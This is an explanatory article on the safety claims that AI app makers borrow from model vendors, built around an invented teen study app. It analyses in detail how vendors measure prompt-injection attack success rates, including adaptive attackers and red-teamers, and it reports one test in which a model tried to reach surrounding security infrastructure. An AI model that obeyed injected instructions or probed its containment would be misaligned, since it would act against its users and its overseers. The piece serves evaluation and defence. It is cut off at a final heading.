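# Safety claims that AI app makers inherit from model vendors

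## Who makes a safety claim about an AI app, and on what evidence

Most apps that offer an AI assistant run on a language model that a different company built. The model vendor develops the model and supplies it to others; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known vendors. The integrator, or downstream provider in EU law, builds a product on that model and offers it under its own name. Integrators usually reach the model through an API, an interface that lets the app send text over the network to the computers that run the model and receive the answer.

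An integrator eventually has to tell other people how safe its product is. App stores want to know before they list it, schools and business customers before they buy it, and regulators perhaps after something has gone wrong. Much of the available evidence comes from the model's vendor, which has tested the model on a scale that a small company cannot match and has published the results. An inherited claim is a statement about a product that rests on the vendor's evidence about the model. Such claims are normal, and a small integrator could hardly do without them, but problems can arise because the evidence is about the model and the claim is about the app.

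In this invented example, a small company makes a study app for teenagers. Students type questions, upload files such as lecture notes, and give the app web pages to read. The app runs on a vendor's model through the vendor's API. The company worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make the model act against its user, for instance by sending a student to a fake login page. So the company has added one filter of its own, which scans each page and file before the model reads it and blocks anything suspicious. Any figures given below for the company or the app are also invented.

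### The parties and what each can see

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Training, the model's refusals, vendor-side filters and monitoring, terms of use | Its own tests in full; traffic that reaches it directly; little of the app's design or audience |
| Cloud host, if there is one | The computers that run the model, access to it, storage of prompts and answers | Traffic through its own service, within its retention rules |
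| Integrator | The app's instructions to the model, its tools, its own filters, age checks, the choice of model | Its own code and users; of the vendor's work, mostly what the vendor publishes |
| App store | Listing, age rating, removal | The app as submitted and the integrator's answers to its questions |
| User | What to type and upload, and how far to trust the answer | The screen |
| Regulator | Orders and penalties | Public claims, and the documents it has the power to demand |

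According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), each party in an AI supply chain generally sees and controls only the components it manages, and typically nobody can observe all of them.

A vendor may know little about the products built on its model. The US consumer group PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five vendors, as Futurism reported in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI had earlier suspended the maker of a real AI teddy bear, Kumma, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). It did so after PIRG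 tested the toy and reported that it gave details of how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sexual matters.

Many integrators get the model from a cloud company that runs it for them, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. Amazon does not currently share Bedrock customers' prompts or the model's answers with the model vendor, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to some recent Claude models, but Amazon does the reviewing, on text that it keeps for up to 30 days. Amazon keeps no text for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Whether anyone can look back over the study app's traffic for signs of abuse therefore depends on the model version and on where the app gets the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a company that buys through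 a cloud host has a contract with the host but may have none with the vendor, which is awkward if it wants to ask how the vendor ran a particular test.

When something fails, each of these companies can blame another. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, tries to settle in advance who is responsible for what. One of its worked examples is close to the concern about the study app. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model vendor accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud host is responsible for the isolation that contains the damage. The app's developer is responsible for input checks and for access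 controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach and for having an incident plan. The study app's maker is both developer and deployer.

CoSAI's principle of one accountable party per component is hard to follow, even in CoSAI's own guidance. CoSAI lists output filtering among the developer's responsibilities, but its table of roles makes the vendor accountable for content filtering and gives the developer only a supporting role. An integrator that reads only the table could conclude that it isn't responsible for filtering.

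### System cards and safeguards

Most of what an integrator knows about a model's safety comes from the system card, the document in which the vendor reports how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons and hacking to child safety, prompt injection and honesty. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside testers for some. Unless otherwise noted, the results are for the final version of the model with safeguards included, so a reader has to check each test for exceptions.

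According to the card, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, than over the API with no system prompt (the text that a product places ahead of every conversation). The improvement came from safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. The study app's maker writes its own system prompt, so the app does not get the benefit of Anthropic's.

A published figure can also overstate the risk in an app. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an update ahead of a model release, reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of one set of trials. It adds that the trials ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards and do not describe normal use. An integrator's app may therefore have more or less protection than the model had in the vendor's tests.

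A safeguard here is any measure that prevents or stops harmful behaviour, and the safeguards working together in one product are its stack. The vendor provides some of them. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it applies wherever the model runs. The vendor may add classifiers, which are programs that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. It may also search past traffic for abusers and set tighter limits on risky accounts. OpenAI describes all of these for Astra, together with a monitor that halts actions the model may not have authority to take. When the monitor halts an action in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue, but over the API the task stops and the integrator has to decide what its user sees next.

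Other safeguards exist only if the integrator builds them. The suggestions in Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* include requiring users to open an account, storing an ID with each request, suspending repeat offenders, having people review flagged prompts, and confining users to a limited set of prompts or a fixed body of material. The last measure would be a strong one for a study app, but this app can't use it because it reads any page on the web. The integrator is also responsible for rules on what the model may do. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the developer solely responsible for the actions of Google's agent services, and forbid the developer to bypass requests for human confirmation automatically.

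Vendors also make safeguards that the integrator has to switch on or run. Anthropic offers API customers extra safety filters on request. Google leaves the choice of suitable safety settings to the developer. OpenAI has written filter policies for teenage users, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, for a safety model that developers can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes these policies as a starting point and no guarantee of teen safety. An integrator could therefore advertise its vendor's protections for teenagers without having turned them on.

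An application-side filter is still useful when the vendor runs its own. In its guidance on dividing these responsibilities, Microsoft calls for one safety system at the platform that serves the model and another at the application, because plugins and data connectors bring in outside material at the application. In the study app, that material is the web pages and the uploaded files.

Vendors differ on whether their models may be used in apps for teenagers. Google's terms rule out using the Gemini API in any app aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, so the study app could not use it under those terms. Anthropic permits apps for minors, but its guidelines call for additional safeguards such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and for telling users that they are dealing with an AI. It says that it may supply a child-safety system prompt, and that technical measures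 of this sort are "not infallible". Anthropic's own consumer products are for adults only, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*.

### Three statements that sound alike

"The model passed this test" is a claim about a past event, and the vendor can support it because it ran the test. An integrator can repeat the claim if it also states the test conditions, since the claim has no definite meaning without them. The conditions are everything the vendor held fixed: the model version, system prompt, tools, active safeguards, attacks, number of attempts and grading method.

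The claim "The product has these safeguards" describes how the integrator built the app. The integrator is the authority on this claim and can prove it with code, settings and logs. The claim doesn't cover how well the safeguards work, so it would be true of the study app even if the app's filter missed nine attacks in ten.

"The product is safe for this use" is a judgement about the whole app in the hands of particular people, and it depends on which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. A vendor that has never seen the app cannot make that judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers that those building a product are best placed to understand its risks. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI advises model vendors rather than app makers, but it also notes that app developers need to evaluate the risks of their specific use. For the study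 app, that would mean finding out how it responds when a fourteen-year-old asks about crash diets during biology revision, which a prompt-injection score does not measure.

The first two statements can be true while the third is false. Suppose the study app's store page reads "built on a safety-tested model, with extra protection for teens". Literally, the line means only that the model was tested for safety and that the app has a feature to protect teens, but a parent will take it to mean that the app is safe.

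### The tempting inference

The company would also like a number for its store page. In this invented example, the vendor's system card reports that 2% of prompt-injection attacks succeed against the model. The company has tested its own filter and found a miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that the filter lets through, of 10%. Someone on the team multiplies the two rates and concludes that only 0.2% of attacks get through. Of 1,000 attacks, the filter would stop 900, and two of the remaining 100 would succeed against the model. Based on this calculation, the store page can say that the app blocks 99.8% of attacks.

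This argument is understandable, because the way people talk about layered defences encourages it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 was zero in Anthropic products with a feature called Auto Mode turned on, and 3.7% without it. Auto Mode has two layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions, and according to the article an attacker has to beat both "independently". That is a fair description of the design, since an attacker must pass both barriers. As a statement about probability, it would be a much stronger claim, that an attack which has beaten one barrier is no likelier than any other to beat the next. The zero did not depend on that assumption, because it was a result for the model and the protective software running together. The study app's 0.2% comes from multiplication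 alone, as nobody has tested the app's filter and model together under attack.

For the multiplication to hold, three things have to be true:

1. The 2% means what it seems to mean, which is that someone who attacks the model succeeds about one time in fifty.
2. The 2% holds for the study app, with its own system prompt, tools, web pages and files, and not only for the set-up in which the vendor ran the test.
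3. The two layers fail independently. The model must fall for 2% of the attacks that have already got past the filter, and not just 2% of attacks in general.

The company's own 10% figure raises similar questions, but the company ran that test and can look up the answers. The three premises about the vendor's figure are harder to check from outside the vendor, and the next three sections cover them in turn.

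## What a vendor's robustness figure measures

A published 2% can mean that one attack in fifty works, which is how the study app's team read the vendor's figure. It can also mean that an attacker with fifteen tries has one chance in fifty of getting through, or that attackers broke one test scenario in fifty at least once. A model with a 2% rate per attack may be much weaker than a model with a 2% rate over fifteen tries.

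An attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = attacks that got the behaviour the attacker wanted ÷ attacks counted

Testers can fill in both halves in many ways, so two careful testers can publish very different percentages for the same model.

### How testers arrive at the fraction

To get the numerator, someone or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injection worked. Other testers have a person or a second language model read the transcript. The grading rule matters as much as the grader. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page get the study app to show a student a link to a fake login page. The attack succeeded if the rule counts any obedience to hidden instructions, but it failed if the rule counts only stolen passwords, since no student took part in the test to type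 one in.

The rate's denominator can be the number of attempts or the number of scenarios, which are test set-ups with a task, some tools and a goal for the attacker. It can also leave out some attacks. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered, so a trap on a page the model never opened did not count. This is a sensible way to measure the model, but it gives a higher number than the share of all planted traps that do harm.

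A robustness figure also depends on the choice of attacks. A fixed set is a list of attacks that the tester runs unchanged against each model, so the test is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

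Two results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how much these choices can change a figure. In Anthropic's browser test, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against the model with the company's improved safeguards and 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 63%, also for 100 attempts, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the 63% is the chance that at least one attack in 100 succeeds. The tests also used different attacks, so nobody can convert one figure into the other, but an integrator could truthfully quote either as the model's attack success rate after 100 attempts.

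### The Claude Opus 5 results

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has four sets of prompt-injection results. The first comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, describe the public competition that the benchmark grew out of. For the benchmark, participants looked for attacks against leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a desktop. An attack counts if it is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money. The study app's fake login link would fit that list only loosely.

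The organisers removed duplicates from their pool of attacks and kept those that worked across several models, which left 1,130. Anthropic ran these against Opus 5 with no safeguards beyond the model itself, and with extended thinking on, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once.

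So the card does contain a 2% figure, but it isn't the one the study app's team had in mind. Anyone who read it as a per-attack rate would overestimate that rate tenfold. Quoting only the 0.2% would understate the risk, since real attackers can try again. The 0.2% also rests on little data. Anthropic gives no counts here, but if it ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, 0.2% would be two successes.

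This benchmark may be harsher or milder than real life. Selecting attacks that work on many models makes the set harder to resist than an arbitrary one. But the participants did not develop their attacks against Opus 5, and a determined person working directly on that model might find more effective ones.

For the other three tests, Anthropic used what it calls adaptive evaluations. The coding and desktop-use tests used Shade, a Gray Swan attack tool that combines automated search and learning with human insight to get better at exploiting weaknesses. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people companies hire to attack their systems. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking on.

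| Surface | Scenarios × attempts | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding row, Shade failed in more than 99% of its attempts but still broke into a third of the scenarios. The share of successful attempts is the natural figure for comparing two models. A security officer wants to know whether a persistent attacker eventually gets in, and the share of broken scenarios comes closer to answering that. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to another of its models, Mythos 5, the share of successful coding attempts fell from 0.45%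 to 0.41% while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

"Safeguards on" also means different things in different rows. For coding and desktop use, Anthropic switched on only the probes, the layer of auto mode that scans incoming material. For the browser, it switched on both layers. Without either layer, and with extended thinking off, attacks succeeded in 15 of the 129 browser scenarios. In the desktop test, the probes made no clear difference. With extended thinking off, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on, but Anthropic attributes this to one extra success in 2,800 attempts and considers it noise.

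The term "adaptive" also needs qualification. In the coding test, Shade had refined its attacks on the same 40 scenarios, but against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used the trained attacker on Opus 5.

### Why attempts cannot be compounded

The risk from repeated attacks can't be reliably calculated by assuming that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, with a single-attempt success rate of 0.2%, the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, for 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would still give 2.2%.

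The same calculation goes wrong in the same direction for other models, and by more as the attempts pile up.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
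| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that a model is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. The desktop test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. About 15 of its 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the fourteen scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had the average 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would be expected to break about two thirds of the scenarios, but the attacker broke only one.

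Whenever success rates differ between scenarios and attempts within each scenario are independent, the average chance of a break-in after several attempts is lower than it would be if every scenario had the average success rate. Extra attempts add nothing in scenarios that are already broken or never will be.

Simple compounding usually overstates how often a persistent attacker breaks in across a whole test, but it is not a safe upper limit, because an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who only repeats. The average can also hide a weak scenario, and a product that resembles it faces roughly 7.5% per attempt, fourteen times the published rate. The practical rule for an integrator is to quote the vendor's figure only for the number of attempts tested. The IPI results at 1 and 15 attempts, for example, cannot be used to derive the rate at 1,000.

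It is also unclear what counts as an attempt once a product is live. Anthropic points out that a single instruction injected into a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a target. If 5,000 students give the study app the same poisoned page, the attacker gets 5,000 attempts from writing one attack.

### The same model on different surfaces

The robustness of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, depended on where the attack arrived. In a constrained coding environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards, as VentureBeat reported from the system card. When the model operated a desktop through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

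Those last two percentages exactly match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the later Opus 5 card has 14 desktop scenarios. If this test also had 14, each scenario was worth about seven percentage points, so the decimal place suggests more precision than the test had.

An integrator whose product works on a desktop could have advertised a "0% attack success rate" and cited the vendor correctly. The opposite mistake would have been to treat the 78.6% as a property of the model and rule the model out for coding work. Some of the difference between the two rates may come from the test scenarios rather than the surface, since a vendor needs different tasks to test each surface. The gap is also not a fixed feature of language models, because the coding and desktop rates for Opus 5 are almost equal.

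The ranking of models also changes between tests. On the IPI benchmark with 15 attempts, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of Anthropic's models at 2.0%, followed by Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Sonnet 5 at 5.9%. In the browser test with no safeguards, Sonnet 5 did best at 0.93% and Opus 5 came second at 3.70%, while attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts. A buyer who chose Mythos 5 over Sonnet 5 because of the IPI figure, and then built a browsing product without safeguards, would have chosen the model that did about thirty times worse in the browser test.

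The number of turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. For *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from leading developers with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. The two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. Conley and Chang argue that a single-turn success rate alone may not be enough to base a security decision on.

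### What zero successes can show

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. That is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily be absent from a small sample.

There is a standard way to calculate how much room. Suppose that attacks would succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like these. The chance of seeing no success in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, by the usual 95% convention, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

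(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 129 scenarios, *p* is about 2.3%. If attackers could break one such scenario in 43, a test of this size would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

The 2.3% is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. The result is strong evidence that auto mode helps, because the same model lost 11 scenarios without it. But it is poor evidence for small differences between good systems. The older Opus 4.8 lost one scenario in 129 with auto mode on, and that difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

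It is safer to calculate the bound from the 129 scenarios than from the 1,290 attempts, ten per scenario. Counting attempts would shrink the bound to about 0.23% (3 ÷ 1,290), but it assumes that ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as ten attempts in ten different scenarios. The results without safeguards suggest otherwise. There, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and if those successes had been scattered at random, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did, because successes clustered in the same scenarios. For the same reason, the clean results with extended thinking on and off do not add up to 258 trials, as both used the same scenarios.

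The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the situations the claim is about. The 2.3% accounts for chance in sampling, but no formula can correct for unrepresentative trials. Anthropic curated the 129 environments, chose ones in which the model was sure to see the attack, and kept them out of training. Most ordinary web pages are harmless, which would lower the rate in everyday use, but next year's attackers will use methods that are not in the set, which could raise it.

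The rule also works in reverse, to show how many trials are needed to support a number proposed for a store page. The study app's team would like to say that fewer than 0.2% of attacks get through. Supporting that claim takes about 1,500 independent and representative trials with no successful attacks, or about 3,000 if the figure is 0.1%.

### Setting OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's

OpenAI also publishes prompt-injection results, but sorts them by how the attack reaches the model. The system card for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, reports that attacks made directly through the chat rarely succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

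The two companies define prompt injection differently. Anthropic's card defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in the results that an agent gets back from its tools. That definition excludes what OpenAI measures as direct injection, so OpenAI's low rate for direct injection has no counterpart in Anthropic's prompt-injection tables. For the study app, the concern is web pages and uploaded files. If its maker used a GPT-5.6 model, the higher set of figures would be the relevant one, even though the lower set would look better on the store page.

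If one vendor's card reports 1% and another's reports 3%, an integrator can call the first model safer only if both vendors tested the same channel, counted the same unit (attempts or scenarios), allowed the same number of tries, had the same safeguards on and graded by the same rule. Separately designed tests almost never match on all of these. An integrator also can't be certain that the GPT-5.6 figures apply to the GPT-6 models that replaced GPT-5.6, so it needs results from the model it buys.

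A shared benchmark removes most of these problems. On the IPI attacks, Anthropic measured a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and 2.0% against Opus 5. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%. A gap this large on the same attacks is real evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better than the other vendors' models.

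In this comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with no added safeguards and its competitors' through their public interfaces, where safeguards may or may not have been running. If they were, the test favoured the competitors, which makes Anthropic's lead more impressive. But the test put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a disadvantage. It was one of the models that participants attacked while producing the benchmark material, so some of the attacks were unusually well suited to it, and Anthropic marks its result as not directly comparable. Anthropic also came top of a table that it published itself. Independent testers could settle any doubt this raises by running the same attacks under the same conditions.

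Measured rates vary widely between models from the same company. The two other GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4% and 43.9%. An integrator that chose Luna but quoted Sol's figure would understate the measured rate by more than half.

### Why vendors publish these figures

VentureBeat writes that prompt injection was for years a known risk that no one quantified. Publishing attack success rates lets customers question the vendor's figures and helps the vendor see whether a new model is better than the last. Anthropic's choice of tests reflects the need to compare models. It dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the test could barely distinguish them. The replacement had more varied and realistic scenarios and separated the models better at low numbers of attempts.

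A test that a vendor picks because it separates models well doesn't represent the attacks customers will face, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, who works directly on the test scenarios and gets many tries. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. By that argument, the rates for the model alone should overstate everyday risk. The argument is weaker for an app like the study app, which anyone could download and probe at leisure.

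Anthropic also notes that the Opus 5 card lacks results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model for rewards. Earlier cards included such results, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not yet running when the card came out. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

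These reservations tend to get lost when people repeat a figure. The day after the card appeared, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The card describes Opus 5 as the most robust *Opus-class* model, and attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 in both the coding and the browser tests. Cherny's statement is therefore true for the IPI benchmark but not for those two tests. The Decoder's article limits the near-immunity to Anthropic's own software, but its headline is less careful. An integrator that copies Cherny's quote or the headline is relying on someone else's summary of the card's table.

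The figures also go out of date quickly. By September 2026 Anthropic had a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, and called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the IPI benchmark. The same model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so its gains against injected instructions did not extend to plain misuse. Anthropic announced the next versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their card has its own prompt-injection section, judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Less than four months after the Opus 5 card came out, Opus 5 was two rounds behind Anthropic's newest models, and the card's figures apply only to apps that still run on it.

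## When the vendor's figure applies to another product

An app that runs on Claude Opus 5 still differs from the set-ups in which Anthropic tested the model. The study app has its own system prompt, teenage users, and the web pages and files those users bring. Each difference can raise or lower the attack success rate, so the team can't assume the vendor's 2% applies to the app.

These are the conditions most likely to change between a vendor's test and an integrator's product:

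| Condition | How the app can be safer than the test | How it can be riskier |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Clear limits on subject and tone | No safety instructions, or instructions that work against the model's training |
| Tools | No means of sending data, spending money or changing files | Access to private data together with the power to act |
| Retrieved documents | A fixed collection that someone has vetted | Any page or file that a stranger can write |
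| Fine-tuning (further training on the integrator's data) | Practice in refusals that suit the product | Training that weakens the vendor's refusals |
| Language | A language that the vendor tested and the model handles well | A language missing from the vendor's tests |
| Users' age and purpose | Known adults with a narrow task | Teenagers, people in distress, anonymous attackers |
| Length of conversation | One question and one answer | Long exchanges in which a user can steer the model step by step |
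| Safeguards in the vendor's own app | The integrator builds stricter ones | The integrator has none of them |

### Claude with and without Anthropic's instructions

The Opus 5 system card reports different safety results for claude.ai and the API. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests over the API with no system prompt, and again with a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt. In the single-message test, which covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, 3.66% of the answers over the API helped with the harm that the user asked for, compared with 1.46% with the claude.ai prompt.

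Anthropic publishes the share of good responses. The table below shows the remainder, the share that went wrong.

| Test of Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas, single message | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Disordered eating, single message | 3.11% | 0.33% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 0.72% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversation | 31% | 10% |
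| Child safety, single message | 0% | 0% |
| Child safety, whole conversation | 14% | 1% |
| Election integrity, whole conversation | 9% | 9% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |

The failure rate over the API was about nine times as high as on claude.ai for disordered eating and fourteen times as high for child-safety conversations, but there was no difference for elections. Because the gap varies so much by subject, an integrator can't multiply a claude.ai figure by a single factor to get the API figure.

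A likely reason is that Anthropic wrote some of the instructions to correct particular faults. In conversations about eating disorders, for example, Opus 5 tended to calculate calorie totals and body mass index to convince people that they were eating too little, although specialists advise against emphasizing such numbers. In conversations about self-harm, its answers were often too long and detailed. The updated claude.ai prompt tells the model to keep answers short where appropriate, avoid naming methods of suicide or self-harm, and point people to licensed professionals.

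The comparison doesn't isolate the system prompt, though, because the API figures combine runs with extended thinking on and off, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with thinking on. Thinking may therefore account for part of the gap. Both columns also leave out the real-time probes and later monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. Some margins of error are wide, at nine percentage points either way for both suicide and self-harm results, but the gap there is too large for them to explain.

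The study app matches neither column. If its system prompt covers only homework and tone, the API column is the better guide. The company could add safety instructions, which Anthropic encourages API developers to do when users may include minors or people in distress. It could start from Anthropic's own system prompts, which are published. But the last row of the table suggests that the app might then refuse more harmless requests, since such refusals were about five times as common on claude.ai as on the API. The company would also have to test the result, because instructions written for an adult chat product may work differently alongside instructions about homework.

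Other protections in a vendor's tests can be just as hard to carry over to another product. Anthropic ran its browser test of Opus 5 inside Claude Cowork, one of its own products, and no attacks succeeded once auto mode was on. The study app has neither Cowork's software nor auto mode, so that result does not apply to it.

Even within one company, a safeguard may cover some routes to a model but not others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were off for 11 months for exchanges with its contractors. An integrator that reads "we run classifiers on this model" still has to check whether they run on the route its app uses.

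### Conversations, users, languages and tools

Students often stay in one conversation for a whole evening's homework. In the card's child-safety tests over the API, Opus 5 failed on none of the single harmful messages but in 14% of the conversations. The two results come from different test cases, so the difference isn't due to length alone. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. Opus 5 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout, so more turns gave it more chances to fail. A parent would probably still care about the whole conversation, so a single-message score is the wrong one to quote for a tutor that students talk to at length.

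The users' purpose also matters, though less obviously. Across several subjects, Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. In one child-safety case, the model treated a request to research grooming tactics as well meant and gave more detail than Anthropic thought wise. A study app will receive many requests with similar framing, for essays, short stories and class projects. Nearly all will be genuine, which lowers the share of requests that lead to harm, but someone with bad intentions can easily blend in.

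Child-safety tests, as Anthropic describes them, largely concern people who want to exploit children. Readers can also easily misread the scores as a measure of how well a model suits children. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the study app gives a fourteen-year-old sensible answers.

Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The headline rate combines all seven, so it might not show a weak result in one language. Anthropic did not test other languages, such as German or Spanish. The integrator's own filter may also perform differently in other languages if the company built it from English examples.

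Tools can change how a model handles a harmful request and how much damage it can do. When given control of a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious tasks and the older Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%, although Opus 4.8 had done slightly better on harmful chat messages over the API. The chat and computer tests used different requests, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of tools, but a buyer who compared the models on chat alone would have picked the weaker one for computer use. The study app has few tools, which limits the harm it can do. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

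When an app retrieves documents from the web, how easily its model can be misled depends partly on the subject. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, cites the group's earlier finding that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting data voids, which are topics with little authoritative information. A student who asks about a local history topic covered by only three obscure pages is therefore more exposed than one who asks about photosynthesis.

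Fine-tuning differs from the other conditions because it changes the model itself. Further training can weaken the vendor's refusals even if none of the new examples is harmful, or strengthen them if the integrator includes good refusals among the examples. Either way, the vendor's figure describes a different model from the one in the app. Integrators that start from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, may not know its background or how it behaves. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* analyses 500 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and identifies gaps in what developers can learn about a model's heritage, the source of its alignment and its observed behaviour. The study app avoids this problem because it uses its vendor's model unmodified.

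### A dispute over voting information

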